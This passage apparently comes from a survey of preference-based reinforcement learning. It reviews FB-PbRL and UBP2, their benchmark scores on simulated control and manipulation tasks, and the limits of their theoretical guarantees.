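Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, study a learner that can't explore at all. It receives stored trajectories without rewards, which an earlier algorithm collected by seeking out unfamiliar states. From these it learns two neural networks, F and B, whose inner product

⟨F(s,a,z), B(s′,a′)⟩

predicts how often the robot will later be in state s′ and take action a′, with distant visits counting less. The vector z specifies which policy the robot follows after taking action a in state s. This resembles the factorisation of a low-rank MDP, but it covers the whole future instead of one step.

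If the reward is linear in B, the learner only has to find the right z and then choose the action with the largest ⟨F(s,a,z), z⟩. As in REGIME, it fits z to people's comparisons with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is a convex problem when B is fixed. The full method, FB-PbRL, then adjusts F, B and z together, because features learned for all tasks may not suit a particular task.

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on 16 simulated control tasks, using 2,000 computer-generated comparisons per task. The table shows average scores out of 1,000, with the best of five other methods that learn from preferences in the third column.

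| Group of four tasks | FB-PbRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 622 | 313 |
| Walker | 763 | 254 |
| Quadruped | 847 | 631 |
| Point mass | 571 | 338 |

In a separate test on the quadruped tasks, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. Yang and colleagues also compared FB-PbRL with methods given the true rewards of 10,000 transitions. It did better than all of them on the cheetah and quadruped tasks, but worse than the best of them on the other two task groups. With real human labels, it was clearly ahead on one manipulation dataset, about level on a second and slightly behind on a third.

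### Planning with a learned model

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the model oracle because it learns where actions lead. It trains several neural networks for each of transitions, rewards and long-term values. Before every action, it simulates many possible futures and prefers those with high predicted rewards or large disagreement between the networks. The exploration isn't reward-free, since the predicted rewards influence it from the start. Once the label budget runs out, the robot switches to a policy trained on the learned reward.

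On ten simulated manipulation tasks, UBP2 averaged a 76% success rate over a million training steps, so the figure reflects both how fast it learned and how well it performed by the end. Two methods without a transition model averaged 61% and 62%, and a version of UBP2 that ignored uncertainty averaged 63%. A program again supplied the labels, and the label budgets came from earlier work.

When Nabail and colleagues also removed the bonus for uncertain transitions, the average fell to 70%, but removing the bonus for uncertain rewards hardly changed it. This suggests that learning the transitions was the more important part of exploration in these tasks, although the results varied considerably between runs.

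### The missing guarantees

PEBBLE and SENIOR don't assume that rewards are linear in known features, and they don't require exploration to cover everything a policy could reach. FB-PbRL starts with rewards that are linear in features it has to learn. Yang and colleagues prove that the version with fixed features finds a near-optimal policy if the preference data has good coverage and the estimation errors are small. Their result assumes the coverage that reward-free exploration is meant to provide.

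UBP2 models transitions with neural networks instead of assuming they are low-rank or linear. Nabail and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version that always finds the best plan and uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method with explicit error estimates. They acknowledge that the neural networks may not satisfy the bound's assumptions and that the theory could treat preference-learning errors more explicitly.

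None of these systems guarantees a near-optimal policy for every reward after a stated number of episodes and labels. They succeed with far fewer labels than the 10⁸ or more in REGIME's bounds, but these results come from particular benchmarks and mostly use labels generated by a program. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong, the success rate of their query selection method fell on both tasks they tested.

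Without a coverage guarantee, a method can do poorly on some tasks. In the point-mass environment, FB-PbRL scored 927 when the goal was in the top left corner and 6 when it was in the bottom right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to uneven coverage in the stored data, along with too little information from the preferences.
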